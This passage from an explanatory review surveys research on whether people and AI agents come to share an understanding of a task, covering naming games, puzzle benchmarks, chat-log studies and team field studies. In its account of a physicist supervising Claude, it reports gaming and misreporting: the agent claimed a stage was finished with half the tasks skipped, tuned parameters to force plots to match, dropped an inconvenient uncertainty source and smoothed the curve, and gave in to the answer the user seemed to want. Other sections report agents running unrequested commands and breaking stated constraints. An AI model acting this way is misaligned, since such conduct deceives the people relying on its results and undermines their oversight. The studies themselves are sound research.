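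The epidemiologist could also have a second agent examine the same records without seeing the first agent's notes. If both ran on the same model, they would share its defaults, so the second agent wouldn't be fully independent. The trial's researchers warn that, for the same reason, many teams using one model could reach a false consensus.

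## Experiments on whether the two views converge

An epidemiologist and an agent with the same blind spot can look like a pair who understand each other. In both cases, they use the same terms and accept the same charts, and the epidemiologist makes few corrections. Experiments on convergence have to tell these cases apart, which is difficult because every common measure can improve for reasons other than better mutual understanding.

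### Five measures and how each can mislead

| Measure | Sign of convergence | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over repeated trials | The pair gets more cases right | They have memorized these cases, or the person has got used to the interface |
| Words needed | Messages get shorter | The person has given up explaining |
| Shared vocabulary | Both use the same terms | They mean different things by them |
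| Corrections per case | The person corrects less | The person checks less |
| Predicting the partner's choice | Each knows what the other would do | Both would have made that choice anyway |

Suppose the epidemiologist correctly predicts that the agent will count patient D, who came back as an emergency nine days after going home. Almost any readmission rule counts patient D, so this is weak evidence that the epidemiologist understands the agent's rule. Patient A is a better test, because only one of the two rules counts that patient.

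*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) separates deliberate coordination from answers that match by default. It asks people and language models 12 open questions, such as naming any city in the world. In one condition they simply pick an answer, in another they try to coordinate, and in a third they try to diverge. Two copies of a model that favor the same city will match without taking each other into account, so only matches above the rate in the first condition are evidence of coordination.

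Ratings and task success have similar problems. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks and collected a first and a later rating for 71 of their conversations with language models. Some people changed their rating after they ran the code or tried the recipe and found out whether the answer was any good. *RealCLI* (2026) compared 33 configurations of command-line agents and found that models with similar task success could differ in how they collaborated.

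Detecting disagreement directly would be better. *Are you with me?* (2026) has a language model read a team's conversation and mark the places where members seem to picture the situation differently. As a check, the paper compares two teams searching for targets. The team with fewer discrepancies scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5. Two teams are too few to establish the strong correlation the paper claims.

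### The puzzle benchmark

Poelitz and colleagues designed their joint puzzle to apply several of these measures at once. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern made of four pieces but can't see the full set of pieces available. The other, the Worker, has all 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must build the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions without seeing the target. All four puzzles use the same target pieces in different arrangements, so a pair that has agreed which piece is "the spiral" should find the next puzzle easier.

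Forty people recruited online each did a practice puzzle and then four more with GPT-4.1. Half the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half the pairs, the Helper received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. The other Helpers had only the chat.

| Measure | Expected from studies of human pairs | People with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a shared view | Higher | Higher (χ²(1) = 11.57, p < 0.001) |
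| Accuracy from puzzle to puzzle | Improves | No significant change |
| Total words when the view is hidden | More | No significant difference |
| Words the Helper needs from puzzle to puzzle | Fewer | Fewer for human Helpers, but only with a shared view |
| Names for the pieces | The pair settles on short shared ones | Jointly used vocabulary shrank |
| Clarification and repair when the view is hidden | More | Less |

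The shared view helped because a Helper who could see the board could spot a wrong piece and say so, which doesn't require the partners to understand each other any better. Their errors didn't decrease as they went on, though they should have if the partners' understanding had improved.

The word counts are harder to interpret. Human Helpers with a shared view used fewer words over time without losing accuracy, which looks like a gain in efficiency. GPT-4.1 as Helper also used fewer words over time, but only when the view was hidden. Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to its failure to clarify anything. When one Worker asked whether a placement was right, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. The GPT-4.1 result is also borderline, since F(1, 28) = 3.91 would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold on a standard F test.

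The shrinking shared vocabulary isn't necessarily a bad sign either, since people may have settled on the few phrases they needed. Only GPT-4.1 used most of the phrases for pieces, because it kept repeating long descriptions. The model also used most of the phrases that people used.

Some people also adopted the model's labels. GPT-4.1 needed a number for each piece to move it, and it mentioned these numbers in the chat. Human Helpers then began to write instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This is convergence of a sort, but it was the people who adapted. They had to remember the numbers or ask for a list, while the model kept adding full descriptions to the numbers.

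In the 2013 study by Gergle and colleagues on which the puzzle is based, human pairs who couldn't see the same board compensated by confirming more, describing pieces in more detail and asking more questions. Surprisingly, people working with GPT-4.1 did less clarifying and repairing when the view was hidden, even though they made more errors then. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because the model didn't build on their questions. Counting corrections alone would have wrongly suggested that these pairs understood each other best.

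In one case, a person had the model place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then told it to rotate the piece 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the correction. Poelitz and colleagues call this forgetting. The word may be a little harsh, since nobody had said the rotation applied to every puzzle, but a good partner would probably have tried it or asked. This exchange is also the closest the experiment comes to testing whether a correction carries over to a new case.

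GPT-4.1 is several generations old, and Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to that model. The 40 participants were divided between two roles and two views, so each combination had only ten people. No human pairs did this version of the puzzle, so the comparison with human pairs depends on earlier studies, in many of which people talked aloud. The participants also weren't experts in anything the task required. Most of what an epidemiologist contributes to a count of readmissions is judgment about what the count is for, and arranging patterned tiles requires no such judgment.

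### Two studies of people and AI naming things together

Two studies from 2026 mostly report that people and AI do not converge on shared ways to refer to objects, although Poelitz and colleagues cite both as showing that such convergence is possible.

In the first experiment, from *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions — just not with each other* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs took turns describing 10 abstract Tangram figures over 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times. After each round, both partners saw which figure the describer had meant and which the other had chosen. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. The table compares the first 10 rounds with the last 10.

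| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Overlap with the previous description of the same figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 → 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 | About twice the human figure at the end |

The mixed pairs improved their accuracy by 16 percentage points, slightly more than the human pairs did. But after 50 rounds together, they were still less accurate than two human strangers were at the start.

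GPT-5 could evidently tell the figures apart, because two copies of it ended with nearly perfect scores. The trouble came from pairing it with a person. People mostly compared a figure to something, such as a dancer, while GPT-5 tended to list shapes and angles. GPT-5 also failed to learn from success when it described figures to a person. Its next description of a figure was not significantly more similar to its previous one after a success than after a failure.

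Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its descriptions short. Its messages became as brief as a person's, and accuracy rose a little. But the mixed pairs were still much less accurate than the human pairs, and their overlap in wording did not rise significantly, although 59% of people now thought their partner was human, compared with 12% before.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 as the AI in a task closer to the classic experiments. One partner described 12 pictures of baskets in order, and the other arranged their own copies to match. The partners could chat freely and ask questions if confused. Each pair did four rounds with the same baskets.

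| Who described | Who matched | Pairs | Average change in accuracy per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 points |

Only the human pairs improved. When GPT-5.2 described things to a person, accuracy started at 85%, slightly above the human pairs, and then fell sharply. Some people tried asking questions but gave up.

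Part of that collapse happened because GPT-5.2 sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order after the first round, not because it misunderstood a description. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off its reasoning so that it would reply quickly. In follow-up runs with reasoning on, pairs of agents matched 92% to 100% of the baskets in the last round, compared with 77% in the main experiment. There were only one or two runs at each setting, and none involved a person. They still make it risky to assume that a current agent would get worse in the same way, though they don't show that it would get better.

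### Why shared wording need not mean a shared task model

In the basket experiment, pairs of agents repeated at least 60% of the content words in their descriptions from one round to the next while their accuracy fell. Zeng and colleagues calculate this overlap as follows:

**Overlap = content words shared with the previous description ÷ content words in the new description**

A pair scores 2/2 = 1 if it shortens "leaping dancer, diamond head" to "leaping dancer", and 4/4 = 1 if it repeats the whole phrase, which saves no effort. An agent that repeats the epidemiologist's phrase "readmissions within 30 days" also scores 1, even if the two disagree about patients A and B.

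A person and an AI can also mean the same thing when their wording differs. In the puzzle study, people wrote "the checkerboard" for a piece that GPT-4.1 described as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern".

Two partners may also use the same words without having learned them from each other. To test for this, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared the wording shared by real partners with the wording shared by speakers from different pairs who had described the same Tangram figure at a similar stage of the game. Human partners shared far more wording than the mismatched speakers did, so their common terms came from their history together. For 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, the overlap was close to the maximum and about the same whether or not the agents had played together.

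Follow-up runs by Zeng and colleagues support the same conclusion. Two copies of GPT-5.2 matched 92% of the baskets in their first round, but when GPT-5.2 worked with Claude Opus 4.5, the pair matched only 25% or 33%, depending on which model did the describing. Copies of one model start with the same habits of description, which can be mistaken for common ground until the model works with a partner whose habits differ.

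This can't be the full explanation, because the GPT-5 pairs that Jones and colleagues studied rose from 56% to 99%. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the agents formed real conventions during the game. Perhaps copies of a model share a style of description from the start but still need practice to learn which details distinguish the figures.

Even a convention that two partners really built together covers less than a task model. The convention is a name for one familiar picture, while a rule for readmissions has to apply to patients neither the epidemiologist nor the agent has seen yet.

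Developers can train models to form conventions. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) had models play repeated naming games and rewarded them for being both understood and brief. According to Jones and colleagues, this produced conventions that worked with human listeners, although the model always gave the descriptions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports significant improvement from training on examples of people forming conventions, but its models still fell short of humans. Neither method trains a model to find out how a count will be used.

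### Who moves when agents join a group

The puzzle study found that people adopted an agent's labels, and a larger experiment measured how much people and agents each adapted. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and Qwen agents together in groups of 24. Members met in random pairs for 40 rounds, described the same abstract figure each time, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

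The researchers compared each person's first and last descriptions with the agents' average starting description, and each agent's first and last descriptions with the people's average starting description. A person or agent had moved toward the other side if the last description was closer to that average than the first.

| Share of agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further |
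|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents (not significant) |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.73 | People |

Groups with few agents and groups with many reached similar levels of agreement. However, the final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in groups with few agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in groups with many. People in the groups with many agents also said they agreed less with the description they had ended up using.

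These results need to be replicated. There seems to have been only one group for each share of agents, and the group with the most agents contained just six people. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller Qwen model for a third of the group, similarity rose from 0.53 back to 0.73, so the tipping point depends on the model. The game also rewarded similar wording for its own sake, while an epidemiologist has a reason to insist on one definition over another. Still, the experiment separates how close the two sides ended up from which of them moved, two questions that a single agreement score conflates.

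### Professionals doing their own kind of work

Most experiments with newer agents and real professionals measure something other than convergence. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 93 US workers with an average of 9.6 years' experience in their occupation. The workers completed 386 sessions on realistic tasks from their own fields, each with one of five agents assigned at random, including Claude Code and Codex. AI graders scored the finished work from 0 to 100.

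A good score might be due to the worker or to the agent, so the study separates them with a simple model:

**y = s_A + s_H + ε**

Here y is the score, s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the human's skill at working with agents, and ε is random variation. Suppose one worker scores 80 with the first agent and 70 with the second, and another scores 70 and 60. The model attributes a 10-point difference to the agents and a 10-point difference to the workers.

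Workers in the top quarter for estimated skill, paired with an agent, beat the same agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, compared with 27% for those in the bottom quarter. The skill estimates come from the same sessions, which accounts for some of this difference. Agents that did better alone didn't necessarily do better with a person. Claude Code ranked above Codex and Gemini CLI with human partners but had the lowest solo score of the three.

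The number of messages a worker sent had almost no relation to the score (r = 0.046), which is another reason not to treat short conversations as a sign of understanding. A count of skilled behaviors in the logs correlated more strongly with the score (r = 0.262) but accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Trust was also a poor guide to skill, since the less skilled half of the workers raised their trust in agents by 1.03 points over the study, compared with 0.16 for the more skilled half.

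Shao and colleagues weren't trying to measure convergence, and their data can't show it because the agent and the task both changed from session to session. Their statistical model also has no term for how long a worker and an agent have worked together. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), an earlier project from the same group, has a similar limit. It recruited people with relevant skills or a practical need, such as a trip to plan, to work with a GPT-4o agent. After each session, participants rated the result and their satisfaction, which shows how well the session went but not whether the agent would need less correction next time.

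The user study in *MultiSessionCollab* comes closer, because it kept each person and agent together while the problem changed. Nineteen people solved one problem in each of three sessions, with an agent that had memory and with one that didn't. The table gives the median number of turns.

| Agent and type of problem | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, coding | 8 | 6 |
| With memory, mixed | 6 | 4 |
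| Without memory, coding | 8 | 10 |
| Without memory, mixed | 8 | 8 |

One would expect this if the agent had learned something it could use on a new problem. But three sessions are very few, and fewer turns are weaker evidence of learning than fewer errors. The participants had also adopted a set of preferences for the study and made sure the agents followed them, so they weren't working out what they wanted, and only the agent had anything to learn. Carrying preferences from one kind of task to another remained difficult.

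Few experiments measure convergence on new cases. The naming games repeat the same items, and most of the studies of professionals change the partner. The strongest evidence is still the study in which people did 20 tasks with one agent and the agent's first drafts improved.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments combines the necessary controls, but a hospital could run one that does. It would set aside 40 patient records that the epidemiologist and the agent never discuss. In March and again in June, each would mark which patients count as readmissions without seeing the other's answers. A second agent, working with a different expert at the hospital over the same months, would also mark these records both times.

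| Patients on whom they disagree | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| The epidemiologist and their own agent | 8 | 2 |
| The epidemiologist and the other expert's agent | 8 | 5 |

In this invented example, the epidemiologist and their agent now agree about six patients they used to disagree about and never discussed. The other agent has never interacted with the epidemiologist, but it now agrees with them about three more patients than before, perhaps because both agents read the same new coding manual. The pair's work together would therefore explain about three of their six new agreements.

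The same answers show which side changed its view. A yes-or-no disagreement disappears only when one side changes its answer and the other doesn't. If the agent changed its answer for five of the six patients, it has mostly learned the epidemiologist's rule. If the epidemiologist changed five answers instead, they have mostly adopted the agent's rule, even though the number of disagreements still falls from eight to two.

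## Evidence from everyday use and long-running teams

A hospital could run that test because it controls which records the epidemiologist and the agent discuss. Records of everyday use don't allow such an exact test, but they show how people phrase requests when no researcher has set the task, and what they do when the answer isn't what they wanted.

### A quarter of a million conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analyzed 249,834 conversations with Claude on its website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. (Shao also led the *CollabSkill* study of 93 workers.) The researchers wrote questions, a language model answered each one for every conversation, and an Anthropic analysis tool grouped the answers and gave the researchers the percentages. Nobody on the team read the conversations.

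Most requests were imprecise. The model rated the precision of each user's language from 1 (a vague goal) to 6 (technical terms with explicit criteria for success). The average was 2.74, and the most common score was 2, for a general direction with some context but little precision. (The paper's main text gives the scale as 1 to 5, but its methods and appendix give 1 to 6.) The epidemiologist's request would probably score 3, for being somewhat specific but still lacking key constraints. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the whole result at once.

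People put in more effort when more was at stake. Shao and colleagues sorted tasks into four levels by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm a mistake could do. The average conversation grew from 6.5 turns at the lowest level to 12.4 at the highest, while the precision score rose by only 21%. That fits Clark and Brennan's idea that people give a rough description first and sort out the rest together. But important tasks may also be harder, and a long conversation can mean the model kept getting things wrong.

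At the highest level, people reworked the model's output less often than at the level below (52% of conversations against 60%) and more often just asked it to explain (21% against 11%). Shao and colleagues worry that oversight weakens where it matters most. But the difference may instead reflect the kinds of questions people asked. Legal and financial questions were the most likely to reach the highest level, and someone with a legal question may need to understand the answer more than to edit it.

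### Where the trouble came from

The study defines friction as anything in a conversation that slows the user's progress, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. It found friction in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted. The user alone caused it in 19.4%, nearly always by leaving something out.

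In total, an incomplete request played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations. This roughly indicates how often the gulf of envisioning causes trouble in ordinary chat. The figure may be too high, because the model that assigned the labels had access to each conversation's outcome, and almost any request looks incomplete once someone has misunderstood it. The labels also don't distinguish people who hadn't said what they wanted from people who hadn't decided what they wanted.

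Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Some responses worked much better than others:

| User's response | Conversations with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenging the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asking for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Correcting a factual error | 76.8% |
| All ways of checking for a misunderstanding, such as clarifying questions | 67.1% |
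| All direct repairs, such as supplying missing information | 61.8% |

Rephrasing the same request was less successful, and ended unproductively in about a fifth of cases. People who can challenge the model's reasoning usually know enough to see what is wrong with it, and their knowledge may explain the good outcome, so it doesn't follow that everyone should do the same.

### What makes friction productive

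Shao and colleagues call friction productive when it leads to clarification, refinement or learning. In their example from the WildChat logs, a user asked for a comic video script about "the NK" answering the web's most popular questions, and the model wrote one about North Korea. The user explained that NK meant the Night King, a villain in *Game of Thrones*, and the model wrote a new script.

This friction was productive only compared with leaving the mistake alone. If the model had asked what NK stood for, the user would have had the right script the first time. A high rate of productive friction is therefore good evidence that people can recover from misunderstandings, but much weaker evidence that misunderstandings help them. Misunderstandings may help in some kinds of work, such as software debugging and developing a brand's identity, where friction was both common and often productive.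 People may need to see a wrong answer in this work before they know what they want.

A productive ending also doesn't mean the next conversation will go better. The study can't track a person across conversations, so it can't show whether anyone had to explain "NK" twice.

The labels deserve some caution too. For each question, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on 10 WildChat conversations. The model was 56% accurate at first, and they reworded the questions until it was 100% accurate on those same conversations, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on others. In an account of this study and two others that used its data, Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when the researchers see only groups of conversations and can't read individual ones.

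### Failures that nobody mentions

When the epidemiologist accepted March's chart because the total looked right, the conversation contained no complaint, correction or visible confusion. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count cases like this by having Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, while only 12% were plainly visible and the rest were mixed.

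In one common type of failure, the "silent mismatch", the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that neither points it out. Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, while visible failures were most associated with software development, where running the program often reveals mistakes.

The 79% figure probably overstates how often people overlook a failure. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly, but people also leave without a word when they have what they need.

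The evidence that the labels are reliable is also weaker than it first appears. In 94% of conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether there was a failure and whether it was visible, but both were reading the same short summary of each conversation. They agreed on 86% when they read the conversations instead.

To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof gave four of them 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They add that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained. The changes in behavior are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without clarifying the request in 21.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% for the old models, and made a silent assumption in 10.0%, compared with 15.8%. But it delivered more than the user had asked for in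 27.9%, up from 17.2%.

### When the AI acts instead of answering

Both studies cover chat, and the Stanford team left out Claude's agent products. Programmers' sessions with agents give some idea of what chat studies miss. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 such sessions, cites earlier research in which users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions and pushed back against its output in 41% of turns.

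In one case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked an agent to update a README, the text file that introduces a software project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Better wording probably wouldn't have prevented this, so not every correction is a sign of the gulf of envisioning.

The consequences depend partly on where the agent works. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, agents run from a command line were more likely to break a stated constraint, and the damage could reach the rest of the project or systems outside it. Inside a code editor, faulty code and incomplete instructions were more common, and the damage usually stayed within the task.

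Developers seem to want agents to ask questions at the points where agents have gone wrong before. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that they stepped in mainly when an agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. Of those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous.

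### A physicist and 110 drafts

Logs like these break a long job into separate turns, but in *Vibe physics* Schwartz gives a continuous account of one expert correcting one agent. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 as it wrote a research paper about particle collisions. The standard theory's prediction for the shape of the debris breaks down at one point, and the paper had to fix the prediction there.

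Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check each step. He allowed himself only typed instructions, and never edited the files or pasted in his own calculations. The work went roughly like this:

1. **The plan.** Claude and two other models each proposed a plan. Schwartz had them combine the best ideas, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks. It kept a file of results for each task so that it could look them up later.
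2. **Skipped tasks.** Claude finished 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage and announced that it was ready for the second. Schwartz pointed out the other seven.
3. **The first draft.** After three days there were 20 professional-looking pages. When Schwartz read them closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match, instead of looking for the errors that kept them from matching.
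4. **The faked plot.** Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band that combined three standard sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve.
5. **The wrong formula.** The formula on which the rest of the paper depended was wrong, because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz spent hours confirming that this was the problem. He then needed only two sentences to tell Claude what to derive again, and it did so correctly.
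6. **The missing checks.** Claude didn't know which tests would expose its mistakes. Schwartz named the standard ones in his field, and each revealed errors. Claude carried out each test in about five minutes.

The paper came out on January 5, 2026, after 110 drafts. Schwartz believes its physics is a valuable contribution and estimates that he would have needed three to five months to write it alone.

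Few of these corrections came from an unclear request. The instructions for the uncertainty band, for example, named everything it should include. Schwartz's model of the task differed from the agent's mainly in what counted as done. He wanted results backed by a derivation, while the agent often stopped at a plot that looked right. His expertise mattered most for finding the errors, since the agent could usually fix one after a brief technical remark.

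Some corrections didn't last. Claude kept going back to textbook conventions where the paper used unusual ones, even after Schwartz had made it write the paper's conventions down. It could state the rule and still not follow it, much as pairs in the naming experiments could use the same words but mean different things.

Schwartz also found that if he pressed Claude for long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify it. Some of the apparent progress behind the 81.5% success rate for challenging a model's reasoning could therefore be the model giving in. Checking with GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's errors, but in a few calculations all three models missed the same terms.

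This is one expert's account of one project, published on the website of the company that makes the agent. Newer models have since replaced the one he used. The account also ends when the paper is finished. A second paper written with the same notes would have been a better test of whether the agent had learned what Schwartz meant by "done".

### Who has to find the misunderstanding

Across the 110 drafts, Schwartz had to find most of the serious problems himself. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) calls this weak collaboration. The two sides go through many rounds, but the person still has to notice what went wrong, work out which assumption was missing and steer the system back. In grounded collaboration, the system helps by stating its assumptions and making misunderstandings easier to see. The paper suggests judging a collaboration by who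 does the repair work, since the number of rounds is a poor guide.

The scheme draws on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology companies. Teams tried to get more help from the system by giving it narrower tasks, asking it to restate what it had understood, and making its changes easy to undo. The paper is a conference poster and doesn't report how often any of this happened or whether it improved the work. Still, asking who does the repairs would help explain a drop in the epidemiologist's corrections, since a colleague may have started fixing the charts afterward.

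### Three teams over several months

People in a team also have to keep up with one another. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied two teams and their own research group at Microsoft, where people worked with agents to varying degrees.

| Team | How people built a shared view | How it drifted | How they rebuilt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology researchers (four participants, March–June 2026) | Shared files, and sessions in which an agent questioned the group | Much of the group's discussion never reached the files | Further group sessions |
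| Machine-learning researchers (seven participants, February–June 2026) | Quarterly goals and two-week work cycles | People read the same goal in different ways | Regular meetings |
| The authors' own group (March–October 2026) | A shared store of goals, specifications and transcripts | Written goals stayed the same while the group's intentions changed | Rarely, as outdated goals stayed in place |

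In the biology team's sessions, the agent asked one question at a time, and the group settled each answer before any analysis began. Three people gave three different answers to one question. If the agent had worked with only one of them, it would have learned that person's view, and the others might not have found out about the disagreement.

Much of the reasoning also happened in the group's conversation. People argued about a question, reached an answer and typed it in, but often left out the reasons. When one specialist handed the agent's analysis to another, the second could see what the agent had done but not why. The files kept growing, but they didn't contain a usable account of the decisions.

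The machine-learning team had a similar problem between meetings. Members believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of what would count as success. Agents made this worse by increasing the amount of code and analysis, so each person understood a smaller share of it.

In the authors' group, agents consulted the written goals first. By the time of writing, the store also held 186 meeting transcripts, and a change of plan might be recorded only in one of them. Suppose the hospital's goal file says to count returns to both hospitals, but in June the epidemiologist says in a meeting that the count should cover only one. An agent that starts from the goal file will correctly follow an instruction that is out of date.

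Lindley and colleagues describe all this as a cycle in which people build a shared view, act on it, gradually diverge and rebuild it. They don't think every difference needs repair. The time to check is before acting on a record that may be out of date, if a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. For the epidemiologist, that could mean checking the goal file before the agent sends the chart to the hospital's board, but not before every draft. People don't have to agree completely after the check, as long as they know enough about their differences to take the next step.

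This framework comes from the three cases, and nobody has yet tested it on others. The three cases are small, one concerns the authors themselves, and AI helped to analyze the data. None of them includes a measure of whether misunderstandings became rarer over time.

### An agent that acts before anyone asks

In all three of those teams, people mostly decided when an agent should start. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent called "Team Agent" that could also start work by itself. More than 20 teams at a large technology company added it to their chats and shared files over five months. It could answer questions, file bug reports, schedule meetings and comment on documents. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

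An agent that acts without a request has to infer the whole task from what it sees. Team Agent often got this wrong. It treated every shared file as equally current, so it mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions. One morning a team found that it had left numerous comments demanding corrections to documents that had no errors. It also turned casual brainstorming into formal documents that nobody opened, and it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bug reports.

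The same initiative sometimes helped the team. Team Agent found a design document that a colleague had posted a month earlier and the team had lost track of. The technical lead then approved the document. The agent also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried.

Several participants wanted the agent to earn its independence the way a new employee does. One team gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where people could easily correct its mistakes. This is sensible, but success on easy tasks may reveal less about an agent than it would about a person. As one participant pointed out, an agent can be excellent at debugging and still get social norms wrong, a combination people rarely expect in a colleague.

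People also stopped responding to requests for help in the chat. When Team Agent reacted to a message, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it. In the hospital, a nurse might report in a team chat that a ward has been marking emergency returns as planned. If the agent acknowledges the message, the epidemiologist may think the agent has corrected the count.

The interviews record participants' experiences and don't measure how the agent's accuracy changed. Only four of the 17 participants had used the agent for the full five months, and eight had used it for a month or less. Some of its developers co-wrote the paper, though they didn't take part in the interviews or the analysis.

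Even so, the interviews show why correcting a shared agent can be difficult. One participant compared Team Agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people and described telling it to respond less often. It agreed, but Qadri and colleagues report that the participant had no idea where in its memory the change had gone. Someone in that position can't open a note to check what the change covers, so they have to wait and see whether the agent responds less often.
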